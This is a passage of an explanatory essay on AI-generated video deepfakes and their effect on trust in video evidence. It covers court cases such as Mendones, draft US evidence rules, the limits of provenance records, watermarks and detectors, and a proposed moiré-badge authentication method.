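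Private individuals can face the same accusation. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles, but viewers had learned to associate garbled lettering with image generators, so they mistook a real person who needed help for a fake.

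In Alimardani and Rigot's account, AI added to a distrust that Iranians already had. Iran's government had lied to its citizens for decades, and in June 2025 many Iranians assumed that it was exaggerating the deaths from US and Israeli strikes. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings. Fake emergency alerts made with AI then circulated beside the official ones.

### A fabricated witness and a fabricated meeting

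The best-documented court case so far is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, claimants without a lawyer submitted video testimony when asking for judgment without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that two of the videos were fake. She wrote that the person in them lacked expression, spoke in a monotone, did not pause where expected and seemed "generally robotic". The mouth also did not match the words. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* also lists fuzzy facial features and repeated expressions.

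Several of these are motion cues, so the judge in *Mendones* caught a fake partly by its movement. But she also had help that viewers of a feed don't have. According to the order, as quoted by the legal-technology group EDRM, another exhibit appeared to show the same witness in a real interaction, which gave the judge a clip for comparison. At a hearing in June 2025, the claimant, Maridol Mendones, also mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

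The file's metadata also contradicted the claimant, Mendones, who had tried to blame one video on the witness it showed. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's reply that the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, but Apple's AI features need iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The judge threw the case out in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November.

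The fake was crude by the standards of 2025, let alone 2026. Courts hear only about fabrications that somebody notices, so we can't tell from this case how many better ones have gone unnoticed.

Synthetic video can be used for fraud without ever being tested in court. *Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2024 case in which a finance worker at a multinational firm transferred $25 million after a video call. Every other participant, including the company's chief financial officer, was an AI-generated impersonation. The worker believed the meeting was real, much as viewers in the unwarned tests believed they were watching ordinary clips. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have exposed the fraud, however realistically the faces moved.

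Public lies are easier to correct, but they can spread before anyone corrects them. Qing and colleagues also describe a fake news broadcast from October 2025 in which an Irish presidential candidate appeared to withdraw from the race. The broadcast circulated for hours before it was removed.

### What US courts ask of a witness

The Federal Rules of Evidence set a low bar for showing that a video is authentic. Under Rule 901(a), the side that offers it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side says it is. A witness with knowledge of what the video shows can provide that evidence. If a resident testified that she watched the mayor wade past and that the clip shows what she saw, a court would normally let the jury see it and decide whether to believe it.

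This works when the witness saw the event, but a colleague who only recognises the mayor's face and voice could be sincere and still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says in its May report that a person with knowledge may well think a deepfake is genuine.

The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) to deal with this. It has two steps:

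- A party that claims a generative AI system fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that this happened. Saying "deepfake" is not enough.
- The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this stage.

The challenger must also give notice before trial, unless the court excuses it.

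The draft would probably work well against fakes like the ones in *Mendones*, where the other side could point to the looping picture and the phone's metadata. (It would not have applied in that case, which was in state court.) It would help less against the most convincing generated clips. Shykula and colleagues found that viewers suspected one generator's clips hardly more often than real footage, so a challenger would have nothing visible to show the judge and would need an expert or evidence from outside the video to meet the first step.

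Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose an easier first step, in which the challenger need only identify a specific, articulable basis for believing that AI made or materially altered the item. Judges would routinely consider technical screening, provenance, the chain of custody and expert help, but no single factor would be decisive. The lower threshold would catch more fabrications. It would also create a legal form of the liar's dividend, because a party could impose more work on the other side by challenging a genuine but damaging video.

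The committee thinks judges can already control the broader tactic of telling jurors to trust nothing. Judges can exclude evidence that would confuse or mislead, as a court did in *United States v. Peterson* (2019) when it excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. They can also restrain lawyers. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York reversed a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

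*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises similar, non-binding guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. One example in the guidance is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

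Neither the draft Rule 901(c) nor a companion proposal, Rule 707, is in force. Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to openly acknowledged AI output, such as a face-recognition match, when no expert presents it. It would apply here if a party showed jurors a detector's score without an expert to explain it. The judge would ordinarily require an expert, and would ask whether anyone had validated the program in circumstances like those of the case.

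The committee released Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025 and rewrote it after mixed responses. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, from a US law firm, reports that the committee above it sent the rule back in June 2026 for further study alongside the deepfake question. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

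Rule 901(c) is at an earlier stage. The committee decided in May to refine the text and hold it in reserve, because courts had seen few deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents said they had dealt with the issue. That figure excludes any deepfakes that nobody challenged. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a lawyers' group, refers to a symposium in October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. That month, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts. In late November, both rules were still under consideration.

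### Checks that don't depend on a viewer's eye

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about where it came from and how it was edited. The best-known standard is C2PA. A valid record from a camera is good evidence that a clip is genuine, but Qing and colleagues point out that people can strip, re-encode or forge such metadata. A missing record is weak evidence either way, since genuine footage often loses its metadata too. The metadata in the *Mendones* file was useful because it contradicted the claimant's story, and the judge relied on it only on the assumption that it was accurate.

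Companies such as Google build their generators to hide a watermark in each clip (Google's is SynthID), which software can later find. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a clip is synthetic. Not finding it shows little, because ordinary processing can degrade the watermark, many generators may not add one, and anyone running an open-source generator on their own computer can leave it out. Visible labels are no more dependable. Shykula and colleagues used a paid platform to obtain clips without a visible watermark or logo from four commercial generators.

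Experts can combine many kinds of evidence, but their tools are quickly becoming outdated. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that deepfakes now evade software that Farid built. Shykula and colleagues report that the best of nine published detectors had an equal error rate of 35.9% on their collection. This means that when the detector's threshold is set so that the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of real clips it wrongly flags, it would be right about 64% of the time. Their volunteers' balanced accuracy was also 64%. Retraining on recent clips helps, but an expert in court would have to know which generator to train the detector for.

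Experts do better when they can use information beyond the pixels. Forensic Architecture could compare recordings of the same place, and Kolakowski, who is not a forensic expert, made good use of a phone's model number.

Checking a video against other sources doesn't depend on how the video looks. In September 2026 a clip seemed to show a US aircraft carrier on fire after an Iranian missile strike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found that no credible news organisation had reported such a strike and that the video had been online since at least March, months before the supposed attack. Searching for earlier copies would also expose real footage presented with a false caption. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) describes a video that mixed fake material with real footage from Lebanon and Gaza.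 Checking the motion in the real footage wouldn't reveal the deception, because only the caption was false.

Corroboration takes time, though, and requires a trustworthy source. One witness may have the only recording of an event. In Iran in June 2025, people under bombardment had to judge a warning immediately, during an internet blackout, with no source they trusted.

### A badge whose movement is hard to fake

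Qing and colleagues propose putting a motion cue into the scene on purpose. A speaker wears a badge made of two layers of fine parallel lines, a printed pattern and, on top of it, a plastic sheet of narrow ridged lenses. Where two such patterns overlap they produce broad bands, called moiré fringes, like the ripples that appear when one looks through two fences. With lines p₁ = 0.508 mm apart in front and p₂ = 0.52 mm apart behind, the distance between fringes is

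p₁p₂ / |p₁ − p₂| ≈ 22 mm

The fringes are useful because they magnify tiny shifts. If the badge moves sideways by Δx relative to a camera D away, the back layer seems to slip behind the front one by gΔx/D, where g is the gap between the layers. With a 1 mm gap, a speaker who sways 10 cm at one metre from the camera makes the layers appear to slip by 0.1 mm. The fringes move about 42 times as far, or roughly 4 mm.

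In the recording, the phase of the fringes (their position within the repeating pattern) changes by Δφ while the badge itself moves across the picture by Δu. If f is the camera's focal length, then

Δφ = 2πgΔx / (p₂D) and Δu = fΔx / D

Dividing one by the other removes both the distance and the movement:

Δφ / Δu = 2πg / (p₂f)

Everything on the right is fixed for a given badge and camera, so the fringes and the badge must move in step. A verifier needs only the correlation between the two movements over the clip, not measurements of the scene. Turning the camera moves the badge in the picture but not the fringes, so the software first estimates the camera's rotation from four printed markers on the badge and corrects for it.

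Qing and colleagues filmed 87 clips with 12 people, at distances of one to three metres, and the correlation averaged 0.87. To attack the method, they gave Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and LTX-2 the first frame of each real clip. They made 321 fakes and threw out 229 in which the badge visibly warped or vanished. The correlation for the remaining 92, which looked authentic, averaged 0.57. Generating video from text alone never produced a trackable pattern, even after 15 to 20 rounds of rewriting the prompts.

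The average scores are far apart, but the scores of individual clips overlap. The standard deviations were 0.14 for real clips and 0.21 for the fakes. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off of 0.75 would reject about a fifth of the genuine recordings and accept about a fifth of the selected fakes. An automatic check should catch more of the fakes, because the researchers located the badge by hand when the software would have lost it. Rejecting a fifth of genuine speeches would still be far too much for a court or a newsroom, so the tracking would have to improve.

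The check also works only if somebody wore the badge and either the badge or the camera moved. It doesn't catch a face swap, because the badge on the original person's chest is real. Qing and colleagues suggest giving each person a badge with its own line spacing, or asking a caller to wave the badge in front of their face, which would force the swapping software to alter the badge or visibly distort the face.

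Qing and colleagues also expect problems if future generators learn to simulate the optics. Their control experiment suggests that forgers don't need to wait for that. Seventy clips of the badge they rendered in ordinary 3D software averaged 0.99, higher than the real recordings. A forger could in principle render a badge that follows a generated speaker's movements and paste it into the video. Qing and colleagues considered only a badge cut from another recording, whose fringes would follow the wrong movement, and they did not test that.

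The next table compares how the checks would handle three kinds of deception.

| Check | Fully generated clip | Face swap | Old footage, new caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | caught if a genuine record is expected | caught if the record logs the edit | caught if the record keeps the date |
| Watermark | caught if the generator adds one and it survives | caught if the software adds one and it survives | missed |
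| Expert analysis | depends on the generator | depends on the software | often caught, from the place or the file |
| Moiré badge | usually caught, if the real speaker always wears one | missed | missed |
| Corroboration | caught if others could have seen the event | caught if the person can deny it | caught if an earlier copy exists |

### Whether trust in video is collapsing

People who think trust in video evidence is collapsing have considerable evidence. Viewers who have seen labelled AI video trust the next real video less, half of unsuspecting viewers won't say that an ordinary recording is real, and a president can dismiss pictures of a bombed school. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this uncertainty gives every side in a war an excuse to dismiss documented evidence, and that the people in the footage bear the burden of proving that their grief is real. On this view, better detection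 would not restore trust, because the doubt no longer depends on any particular fake.

Others hold that trust in video always rested on its source and context. Courts required a reason to think a video was authentic long before AI could generate video, and under the Canadian guidance, judges should apply the principles they already have. People can mislead viewers without AI by putting a misleading caption on real footage. Iranians distrusted official claims because of their experience with the officials. Wegmann and colleagues similarly advise teachers that a clip without visible faults is not necessarily authentic, and that viewers should check the source and context as well as the picture.

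None of the experiments above measured trust in video the same way over several years, so they can't show that trust has collapsed. They do show that doubt is easy to raise, though Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's results suggest that, at least until recently, a politician's denial was not enough to discredit a video.

The second view is more convincing about institutions than about strangers. A court, a bank or a newsroom can ask who made a recording, call somebody back or look for a second camera, and none of that becomes harder when generators improve. But people used to have some reason to believe a clip from an account they didn't know, because filming an event was much easier than inventing one. If an unknown bystander posted real footage of the mayor in the flood today, with no second recording, a sensible viewer would have less reason to believe it than ten years ago.
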